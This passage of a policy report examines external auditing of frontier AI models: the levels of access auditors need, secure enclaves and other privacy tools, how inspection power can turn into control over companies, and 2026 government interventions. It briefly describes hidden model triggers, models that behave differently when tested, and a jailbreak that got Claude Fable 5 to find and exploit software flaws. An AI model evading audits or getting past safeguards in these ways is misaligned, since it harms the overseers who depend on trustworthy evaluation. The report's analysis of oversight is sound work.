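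The experiments are good evidence that the right level of access depends on the task, but weaker evidence of exactly how much access is needed. The models in the first two experiments were tiny, with five input features each, and the third covered a single task. Goyal and colleagues didn't test what auditors gain from documents, logs or interviews. A better-designed probe might also do better with the same resources.

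Charnock and colleagues said that different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes. Their example was a hidden trigger that is very hard to find from outputs. This agrees with the cheating-developer result but not with the fairness result. A law that required white-box access for every audit would therefore give some auditors more access than they need. An auditor checking for hiring bias would probably find a few thousand representative applications more useful than the model's weights.

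### Companies' objections

Companies worry most about theft and leaks. Researchers have worked out parts of a closed model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data through an ordinary interface. Deeper access adds new dangers. A malicious auditor could use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack, and a list of a filter's weak points would be valuable to anyone who got hold of it.

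Charnock and colleagues reply that the weights can stay on the company's servers while auditors work on site or through a controlled interface. Companies can also give each auditor only the information it needs and log the auditor's actions. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

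Trade secrets could leak by accident if one auditor works for several developers. Casper and colleagues answer that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor. But they admit that without new laws, companies may find it harder to enforce confidentiality rules on outside auditors than on their own employees.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest developers, but the staff who can set up secure access and supervise auditors are usually busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so the two sides spend less time negotiating.

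Delay may be harder to solve. Twenty business days is about a month, which could hold up a release. The company may also keep changing the model in that time, so the auditors end up testing a version nobody will use. Deeper access can save some time, because an auditor who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words needs fewer samples. Extra documents help only if the auditor has time to read them.

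Most of these replies come from other industries, and few people have tried them on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some privacy-protecting tools are still too slow and awkward for large-scale use. But they consider AL2 "clearly within reach", and companies have already granted parts of it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers details of their safeguards' design and the scores their filters produced.

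### Matching access to the claim

An auditor should start with the exact claim it wants to check, work out what evidence would disprove it, and ask for the least access that would reveal that evidence.

To check that a product treats two groups alike on average, an auditor needs its outputs and plenty of representative data. To check that a model can't help a novice attack a hospital, the auditor needs a version without safety training, permission to fine-tune it and enough time to try. Checking that a model doesn't behave differently when tested requires access to its internals and records of real use. Checking that managers followed the company's safety framework requires documents, logs and interviews, and the model's weights would add very little.

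The company and the auditor may disagree about what access is necessary. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows more about the model and has already decided that the access was worth having for its own tests.

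If the company still refuses, the auditor should make a narrower claim. An auditor who had only the finished product for a week can report that all 3,000 of its attempts to get the hospital instructions failed, but not that the model is unable to provide them.

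## Can a system be checked without handing it over?

An auditor who holds a model's weights has practical control over that copy, and could use it to attack the hospital as well as to test it. The company couldn't stop this by closing an account, because the copy would be on someone else's computer.

A model is hard to get back once it leaks, as Meta found with LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, then a new language model, to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the leak as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. They consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

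The report lists seven risks of giving outsiders access to a model. Someone could steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. Secrets could also leak by accident, thieves could use an auditor's login, and access could continue after the job ends. Any of these could help someone use the model to do harm. The table gives some of the report's ratings, which are expert judgements rather than measurements.

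| What the auditor gets | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Use of the model for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Permission to read the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Permission to change the internals | Medium | High | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Test results | Not applicable | Low | Low |
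| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Queries carry some risk of theft because a competitor can train a new model on the answers. No one can run the model from documents and test results, though an attacker may learn from them where it is weak.

The ratings have no separate row for a model without safeguards, which government testers often receive. An auditor, or anyone who steals the auditor's password, could misuse that model through queries alone, but the company could then cut off access.

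### Supervised rooms and company computers

The simplest protection is to leave the model where it is and have the auditor work in the company's office, on a computer that blocks copying, with a login that expires. The company may also record each session and review it later.

This protects the model better than the test. If the company sees an auditor's questions, those questions can end up in the next model's training data and inflate its scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from model owners too. RUSI's report recommends recording sessions to prevent theft, while the European Commission can make a company turn off its logging.

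The company has to trust the auditor's staff. METR gives each unreleased model a codename, and only the researchers testing that model can see its answers. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices. METR keeps a record of slips and near misses, and has its security tested at least once a year.

Companies including Anthropic, where METR works on company hardware, already use this approach with frontier models. The main burden is people's time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) finds that such arrangements are hard to scale because they typically need long legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits on the questions that can be asked.

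### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that computes on data its operator can't read. The company can put its model in the enclave and the auditor can put in its questions, without either seeing what the other has supplied. Trask and colleagues describe how this works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for it, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
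2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The cloud company that owns the machine would see only scrambled data.
3. The chip signs a "hash" of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. Each side compares it with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to.
4. The company sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted.
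5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

A company may also want to keep the code that runs its model secret, but hidden code could secretly send out the auditor's questions. The proposed solution is to limit hidden code to an agreed list of basic operations, such as adding two sets of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

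Both sides still have to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude against them, and that the software has no security flaws. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves, for instance by inferring secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, sets out the remaining risks and concludes that the technology can't secure a whole system on its own.

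#### Two trials

In 2024 Britain's AISI and Anthropic tried an enclave with the help of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for sharing access to confidential data. In place of their real secrets, they used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took 71 seconds of that.

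Google DeepMind took part in a more serious trial, which it announced in August 2026, where both sides had something real to protect. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using unpublished questions from MLCommons, an organisation that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

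The model is a small one from 2025 that ran on a single graphics chip, though Google calls it "frontier class". The largest models need many chips, and the messages between those chips could leak information. The technical report describes how the test worked but doesn't give the model's scores.

The evaluators also had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its own systems signed and verified the report on what software was running. Outsiders couldn't inspect some of its proprietary code or check it against the agreed list. An evaluator that distrusted Google would therefore have had good reason to refuse. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all this and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

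The enclave hardware adds less than 5% to the computing needed. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

In March 2026 the American government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI when the model, the data or the questions have to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards, but the announcement reported no results.

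### Approved tests on a model's internals

The Gemini trial examined only what the model wrote. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour may also need to inspect the model's internals. An enclave can allow some of that inspection without releasing the weights.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a system for auditing a model without handing it over. The auditor sends a request to software that permits only certain operations, such as recording the model's internal activity or steering it in a chosen direction. The software runs the test next to the model's weights, and other controls limit what the auditor can take away. Pour Demain's earlier work includes *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

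Pour Demain tried using an enclave to audit GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download, with an auditing tool from AISI. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed the tests by 33% to 38% and ordinary use by 5% to 7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote it for Tinfoil, whose enclave product Pour Demain used.

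The extra delay comes from how the tool copies out the activity of each layer. Normally the graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions. The tool turns the recording off, so the main processor has to send instructions one by one over an encrypted link. In one benchmark, a run that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool and the enclave. Most of the slowdown therefore came from inspecting the model, and better software might remove some of it.

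The trial shows that these tests are possible on a very large model, but not that a company would allow them on a closed one. The company would have to trust the software not to release enough detail for someone to rebuild the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks which happened. If you couldn't tell the balls apart, your chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Your friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which is red.

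An AI company could do something similar with its weights, first publishing a fingerprint of them. When the auditor sent a question, the company would return the model's answer with a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted weights produced it. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker, though in this simple version the company would see the question.

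Such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the AI safety research group MIRI. At a thousandfold slowdown, an hour of testing would take about six weeks. No public audit of a frontier model appears to have used such a proof. The proof would also show only which model gave an answer, so the auditor would still have to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

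### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic has tried a similar approach with records of how people use Claude. Three outside teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing any of them.

Each team wrote questions, such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude read every conversation and answered the questions. Anthropic's software grouped similar answers and dropped any group with too few conversations or users. Anthropic's staff reviewed the remaining groups, and the researchers received only descriptions and totals.

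Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes results from teams at Stanford, METR and Oxford, and says the teams could publish findings inconvenient for the company. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The Oxford team found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm.

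Anthropic still had the final say on what data to share. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups for each team, mainly descriptions of how users had got past its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected bad wording had made them misleading.

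Anthropic tested the privacy protections by giving specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

However, nobody could check Claude's answers against the conversations. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even if there wasn't one. Anthropic's researchers handle this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but its chats are more casual than people's conversations with Claude, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the Claude conversations.

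The pilot was research rather than an audit, and its design would suit some audits badly. An auditor might want to know whether anyone had used Claude to attack a hospital. If only two people had, the software would probably drop them because the group was too small. If many people had done it by getting past the safeguards, Anthropic might redact the description of how they got past them. There are good reasons for both rules, but they hide evidence that a safety auditor would want.

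### Keeping the tests contained

Companies also need to protect other people from the tests. In the summer of 2026, cybersecurity tests run by outside evaluators, AISI and the security company Irregular, affected real systems. RUSI's report had noted that a model might misbehave, but it focused on what people might do with access.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its work. Irregular also paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing guidance on containment.

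OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and its rules for monitoring and stopping a test. Evaluators will probably have to justify more of their requests, and a company could use these rules to refuse a test it doesn't want.

AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. A sealed enclave would keep the model away from other people's computers, but the test would be a weaker measure of what the model could do in a real attack.

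### Who decides which questions the tools allow?

Restricted tools can stop an auditor from taking the model, but whoever builds them decides which questions the auditor can ask. RUSI's report makes the developer responsible for every technical control it lists. This can cause problems even when the developer acts in good faith, because its engineers will naturally build tools for the risks they already know about.

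Enclaves don't remove the company's veto either. In OpenMined's system, code runs only if both sides approve it, so the company can refuse a test even though it can't see the questions. An auditor who finds something odd may have to get approval again before following it up, whereas an auditor in the company's office can ask the next question right away if the contract allows it.

Outsiders can build some of the tools themselves, as OpenMined and AISI have done. Companies could also agree to publish the requests they refuse. In its report, RUSI recommends that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common terms for levels of access, shared security standards and ways to learn from incidents. In its summary of the report, RUSI also recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical tests.

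The forum post *Auditor in a box* suggests using an open-source language model inside an enclave as the auditor. The model could repeatedly check a company's internal practices within limits that both sides can verify. That might let an auditor cover far more material, but the two sides would still have to agree on the limits. The model's judgement could also be poor, as in the Hugging Face review.

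All these tools work only on what the company puts into them. A company could load a better-behaved version of its model, and the enclave would correctly confirm that the auditor had tested that version. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes letting users verify that the model answering them is one that complies. Its prototype tested this approach on typical benchmarks with Llama 3.1. No equivalent check exists for documents. A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered an email, but not that the company has handed over every email about the hospital problem.

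## When does the right to inspect become power over the inspected?

An inspector who can't take a copy of a model may still be able to tell its owner what to do. If an official can delay a release, the company has a reason to agree to almost any request that costs less than the delay. Other inspectors see a great deal but can't order anything. METR's staff, for example, work inside Anthropic but can't stop it from releasing a model. The main theories about this difference come from studies of governments, accountants and banks.

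### How inspection changes what it measures

Officials can't easily tax or manage what they can't count. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) argues that states therefore describe what they govern in simplified terms, and often then remake it to fit the description. He uses the word "legibility" for how easily an outsider can read a place or a population.

His best-known example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where rulers wanted to know how much revenue their forests would yield. In one early survey, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of colour-coded nails for five sizes of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree, then counted the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Foresters later built tables that predicted the timber from a whole forest.

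The tables left out nearly everything else people got from the forest, such as grazing, food and medicines. Foresters then cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because such a forest was easier to count and manage. The first crop made a lot of money. The damage became clear only after about a century, when the second crop grew badly.

In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott writes that legibility changes the world it observes "when joined to state power". France, for instance, long taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for generations.

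Scott also describes how an inspector can be the weaker party. An outsider who doesn't know a community needs a local guide, and the guide can mislead him. AI evaluators who may speak only to approved employees have much the same problem.

Michael Power, who taught accounting at the London School of Economics, saw something similar in Britain in the 1990s, when audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and the police. His *Besieged by number-crunchers* argues that power was shifting "from the people who do things to those who police them". Auditors need evidence, so organisations started to favour countable results and formal systems over personal judgement. A closely audited teacher might learn to satisfy the auditor instead of teaching better.

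Power writes in his book on auditing, quoted in Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*, that an organisation's effectiveness is "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself". He also noticed that failure rarely hurts auditing. When the bank BCCI and Robert Maxwell's business empire collapsed, the usual response was to call for more audits.

Verma and colleagues apply Power's idea to AI. To make a system auditable, a company has to keep documents, logs and traceable data, which developers often treat as optional. These records would be useful even without an audit. But staff may complete every form about hacking risks and still miss the hospital problem because no form covers it.

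Neither theory establishes how often this happens. Scott's book is about schemes that failed, so it can't show how many succeeded. Power (2000) conceded in *The audit society* that many of his claims needed more evidence, particularly the claim that audits were spreading outside Britain too.

### Why seeing isn't enough

An organisation can keep perfect records and still answer to nobody. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) argues that accountability requires someone outside the organisation who is entitled to ask specific questions and get truthful answers. Someone must also be able to punish a refusal or an unsatisfactory answer.

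The power to inspect can be separated from the power to punish. A financial auditor examines a company's books, for example, while a court imposes the penalty. Illinois divides these roles between AI auditors and its attorney general, who may see less than the auditors do. This separation makes it harder for an auditor to use the threat of punishment for its own purposes.

Loi and Spielkamp also count public blame and lost customers as sanctions, and a company that volunteers for an audit may face no others. They think such an audit creates accountability only if the company's reputation depends on how well it controls what it does. If customers trust any company with a certificate, a poorly done audit will help its reputation as much as a good one.

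Accountability is narrower than control. A company can be accountable for last year's release without anyone outside it having a say in the next one. But a company that expects punishment will often change its plans to avoid it, so a right to ask questions can become control over its conduct.

### From access to control

An inspector has the most power over a company when the inspector can see something others can't and can choose when to harm the company, and the company has no quick appeal and no other inspector to turn to.

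Private knowledge makes an inspector hard to contradict. If an official says a model failed a classified test, outside experts can't repeat the test and the company may not be allowed to describe it. A university researcher who publishes a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave has much less of this power, because anyone can try the prompt.

The consequence for the company can be a fine, a delay, a lost contract or bad publicity. It doesn't have to be a legal penalty, but it has to be serious enough for the company to care. The embarrassment of a critical METR report might not be serious enough.

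Discretion lets an inspector bargain. A police officer who chooses which speeding drivers to fine can offer one of them a deal, which would be impossible if a camera fined every driver over the limit. Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, also compares inspectors to police, and writes that environmental engineers, nuclear inspectors and examiners of consumer finance companies decide when and how to enforce the law. Vanatta and a co-author (2025) describe American bank supervision as the flexible use of discretion within limits set by rules, not just a check that banks obey the law.

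A company can resist a bad demand if it can get a quick ruling or go to someone else. Many inspectors' decisions are hard to challenge in these ways. According to a Jotwell review of Van Loo's article, front-line inspectors can in practice make rules, enforce them and judge cases, which are the three kinds of power American agencies have. Yet they are largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how those agencies must act.

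Companies can have the same kind of power over their auditors, who depend on them for records and future work and cannot appeal if a company withholds either. Each side can therefore have some power over the other, though rarely the same amount.

### A $20 million request

Suppose an inspector can delay the release of a new model by 100 days, and each day costs the company $1 million in lost business. The inspector asks for a change that would cost $20 million. The company's lawyers think they have a 90% chance of defeating the demand in court, but the case would take a year and nobody would compensate the company for the lost business.

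A delay would cost the company $100 million and complying would cost $20 million, so the company complies however strong its legal case is. The inspector doesn't need to convince the company that a delay is likely, because even a one-in-four chance would make the expected loss from refusing $25 million.

The inspector might ask for a fix to the hospital problem or for a change unrelated to safety, such as making the model more flattering about a government minister. The company's calculation is the same either way. Outsiders might never hear of the request, so a lack of formal orders doesn't prove that an inspector has no influence.

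A deadline helps if it is short enough. If the inspector could delay the release by only 15 days, refusing would cost the company $15 million, and it would refuse. With a 30-day limit, it would still comply. A deadline also weakens good requests as well as bad ones, because the company could wait out the 15 days and release the model without fixing the hospital problem. And since a proper evaluation can take 20 business days, the 15 days would have to start after the testing, when the two sides disagree.

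Written criteria can make it less risky for a company to refuse some requests than others. Suppose the inspector's agency publishes a list of faults that justify a delay and disciplines any inspector who delays a release for another reason. The company might then expect a 10% chance of a delay if it refuses the flattering change and a 95% chance if it refuses to fix the hospital problem. Its expected losses from refusing would be $10 million and $95 million, so it would refuse the first request and agree to the second.

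A second inspector can have a similar effect. Suppose the company can ask for another opinion, which takes ten days and settles the matter. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, its expected cost is $12 million, made up of $10 million for the wait and a 10% chance of paying for the $20 million change anyway. If the request is justified and the company has only a 10% chance of winning, the expected cost is $28 million, so it is better off making the change at once. A court that could rule in ten days would work just as well.

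| Arrangement | Expected cost of refusing an unjustified request | Expected cost of refusing a justified request |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on the inspector | $100 million (company complies) | $100 million (company complies) |
| Delay of at most 15 days | $15 million (refuses) | $15 million (refuses) |
| Written criteria, enforced by the agency | $10 million (refuses) | $95 million (complies) |
| Second opinion within ten days | $12 million (refuses) | $28 million (complies) |

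All this depends on the second inspector being good at the job. If the company could choose one who approved everything, it would only have to wait ten days and would avoid both requests.

### What the auditors gain

Audits can also give power to the people who sell them. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) write that the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) will probably benefit from the audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

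These firms have profited from new laws before. Founders of what are now Deloitte and PwC helped write an 1868 British law that made railways use a type of bookkeeping their firms specialised in. The firms then became major auditors of the railways. Terzis and colleagues say that accountants have since supported many laws that require audits, while fighting attempts to legislate how audits are done.

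Under the EU's detailed rules, the platform writes the first draft of its own audit benchmarks. An auditor who thinks the benchmarks need work can say so and still give a "positive with comments" opinion. Over several years, the platform and auditor could settle on benchmarks that suit them both, with little input from anyone else. Auditors can also leave out a subject if they explain why they couldn't audit it. Terzis and colleagues worry that auditors will use this exception to avoid the hardest questions about a platform's effect on society.

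Whoever writes the benchmark can decide the result before the audit starts. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, not how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A better measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately could have passed it.

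Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose a system's objective, who controls the system, who suffers from its mistakes and who can challenge its decisions. They accept that auditors shouldn't make policy. An auditor can report that the software measures cost instead of need, but legislators and health officials should decide who gets extra care.

So far, the prediction about the Big Four is only partly right for frontier AI. Most of the outsiders working inside OpenAI and Anthropic come from small specialist groups, though Accenture's deal with Anthropic shows that large professional firms want this work too.

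### The case for more inspection

Keeping inspectors out leaves the developer in control of both the model and nearly all the evidence about it. If the developer's managers hide the hospital problem, outsiders may learn about it only when someone attacks a hospital.

The economist Brad DeLong made a historical version of this argument in a reply to Scott, published by Cato Unbound (2010). In the late Roman Empire, the emperor Justinian knew little about what happened in the countryside, where the landlord Flavius Apion's private soldiers beat tenants who displeased him. DeLong doubts that the tenants found the emperor's ignorance liberating. Even with better information, Justinian couldn't easily have stopped the beatings, because Apion also ran Justinian's bureaucracy.

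Loi and Spielkamp make a democratic argument for inspection that doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. They imagine a company that supplies software to a public authority and whose chief executive has better principles than the government. Citizens might get better decisions, but they would no longer be governing themselves. The argument applies better to a model that government departments rely on than to the same model offered as a private chatbot that people can choose not to use.

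Even Power accepts that "very demanding" audits are sometimes needed, because businesses and public bodies tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objects to a narrow kind of audit that crowds out other forms of accountability, including direct contact with the people an organisation serves.

Inspection can spread power by giving someone besides the developer the evidence and a means to act on it. How far that power spreads depends on who else sees the evidence. If one official learns everything and nobody can check that official, the company has less power but the public has gained hardly any.

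In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), the data scientist Eli Talbert distinguishes two kinds of transparency. "Audit transparency" lets regulators see a system's design, training data and results, while "operational transparency" lets the people the system judges see how it makes decisions.

Talbert prefers audit transparency when people have a strong incentive to beat the system, they can work out how, and the system measures something different from what it is meant to achieve. For example, once people understood how credit scoring worked, an industry grew up that helped them raise their scores without making them more creditworthy.

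A filter that blocks requests for hacking help also meets all three conditions, and publishing its rules would mostly help attackers. But someone whose job application was rejected by software needs to know that an algorithm was involved, what kinds of information it used and how to challenge the result. Talbert admits that people will find it harder to challenge decisions if they can't see the details.

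Audit transparency also gives the inspector knowledge that few others have, which is one source of the inspector's power. If the regulator is lazy or biased, the people affected have little evidence of their own. Talbert proposes strengthening both auditors and people's rights to challenge decisions, and letting approved researchers study systems in secure settings, as they already do with sensitive American census data. This last measure seems especially useful because researchers could contradict a regulator without publishing the filter's rules.

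### What bank examiners can teach AI auditors

American bank examiners have long had this kind of power. They see confidential records, can make things difficult for a bank, and have wide discretion. Their history shows which limits might help with AI and how some of those limits fail.

An inspector has less control over private information when there is a right to publish it. American banks generally can't publish what their examiners tell them, partly because bad news could start a bank run. Secrecy also hides weak supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, who hadn't made it fix its problems quickly enough. Customers can't cause a run on an AI model, so there is less reason to keep its inspections secret permanently. The company and the auditor could both have the right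 to publish, after removing details that would help attackers. Terzis and colleagues also propose that auditors list the documents they asked for and didn't get.

Limits on purpose restrict the reasons for which an inspector may burden a company. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, sued the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks. They said its examiners had pressed banks to stop serving them. When the case ended in 2019, the agency acknowledged that some employees had acted contrary to its policies on these lenders. An AI law could forbid officials to use a safety review to win concessions on matters other than safety. The EU already requires its officials to state the purpose of a formal request, but they may never put an informal hint in writing.

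Discretion is harder to limit because inspectors need some to deal with faults that nobody foresaw. *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* describes how ordinary legal doctrine fits bank supervision poorly, and considers combining an agency's internal rules with review by judges. An AI regulator could publish the kinds of danger that justify a delay while keeping its test questions secret.

When there are several inspectors, a company can switch from one to another, but banks have abused this option. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its bank's legal status to move to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Within a year Countrywide was in severe trouble, and Bank of America bought it. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010. An AI company should be able to get a second opinion, but someone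 else should choose the inspector who gives it.

Inspectors also need oversight. After the financial crisis, regulators had private consultants review foreclosures at several large banks. According to Time's *Bank Oversight For Hire*, Promontory, the consultancy reviewing Bank of America's foreclosures, had a staffing company hire and manage hundreds of the reviewers. The regulator eventually cancelled the review, saying it was taking too long. When each party delegates work to another, it is hard to know whom to blame for a bad result. For this reason, Loi and Spielkamp want the law to define auditors' own duties and liabilities. The EU's platform rules help by requiring audit reports to include the contract and identify the staff responsible, although subcontractors remain a weak point.

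Each of these limits takes time and money. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) uses "scrutability" to mean how well the public and its representatives can understand the regulators, the reverse of Scott's legibility. The United States has tried to improve scrutability by making agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose information. These duties make a single decision easier to check, but together they have made government slow. Changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction.

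A frontier model could be obsolete before a process like that ended. It would make sense to reserve the heavier procedures for requests that could delay a release, and to let inspectors ask routine questions freely. A simple rule would cover the $20 million request by requiring an inspector who wants a change before release to put the request and the reason in writing. The company would probably still comply, but a court, legislature or journalist could later find out what the inspector had asked for.

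## Have governments used oversight of AI to steer companies?

In 2026, American officials asked AI companies to hold back new models and keep British testers waiting, and the companies mostly agreed. It is hard to tell how much of this influence came from testing, because the government could also restrict exports or cancel contracts. The connection is clearer in China, where the official test covers politics and a company must take it before launching a public chatbot.

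### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The strongest intervention by the US government began with a test by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

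On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mondaq's law-firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

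Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. It found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. But it complied, and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

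By then Anthropic had promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this built on work it already did with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop.

Officials put pressure on Anthropic through export controls, which didn't depend on audit access, and gained more access as part of the settlement. CAISI's tests may even have helped the company. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the key to ending the controls was reassuring the White House about the safeguards.

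The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order raised questions about whether Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon was also a motive. The administration's allies denied that it was.

### An early look at GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch.

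The White House had been able to preview the model's abilities. A source told Axios that officials intervened because those abilities were "Mythos-like". The preview therefore seems to have given officials a reason for the request, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI agreed. Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

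OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose access to its two best models, so it had good reason to accept even a polite request. But it might have chosen a cautious release anyway. It had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable order, and it already limited access to a separate model for cybersecurity work.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the companies' lists of early-access partners began to require government approval in July. A White House official replied that participation was "voluntary" and that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases", although Lutnick had used the word "approve" a few days earlier.

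### Keeping British testers waiting

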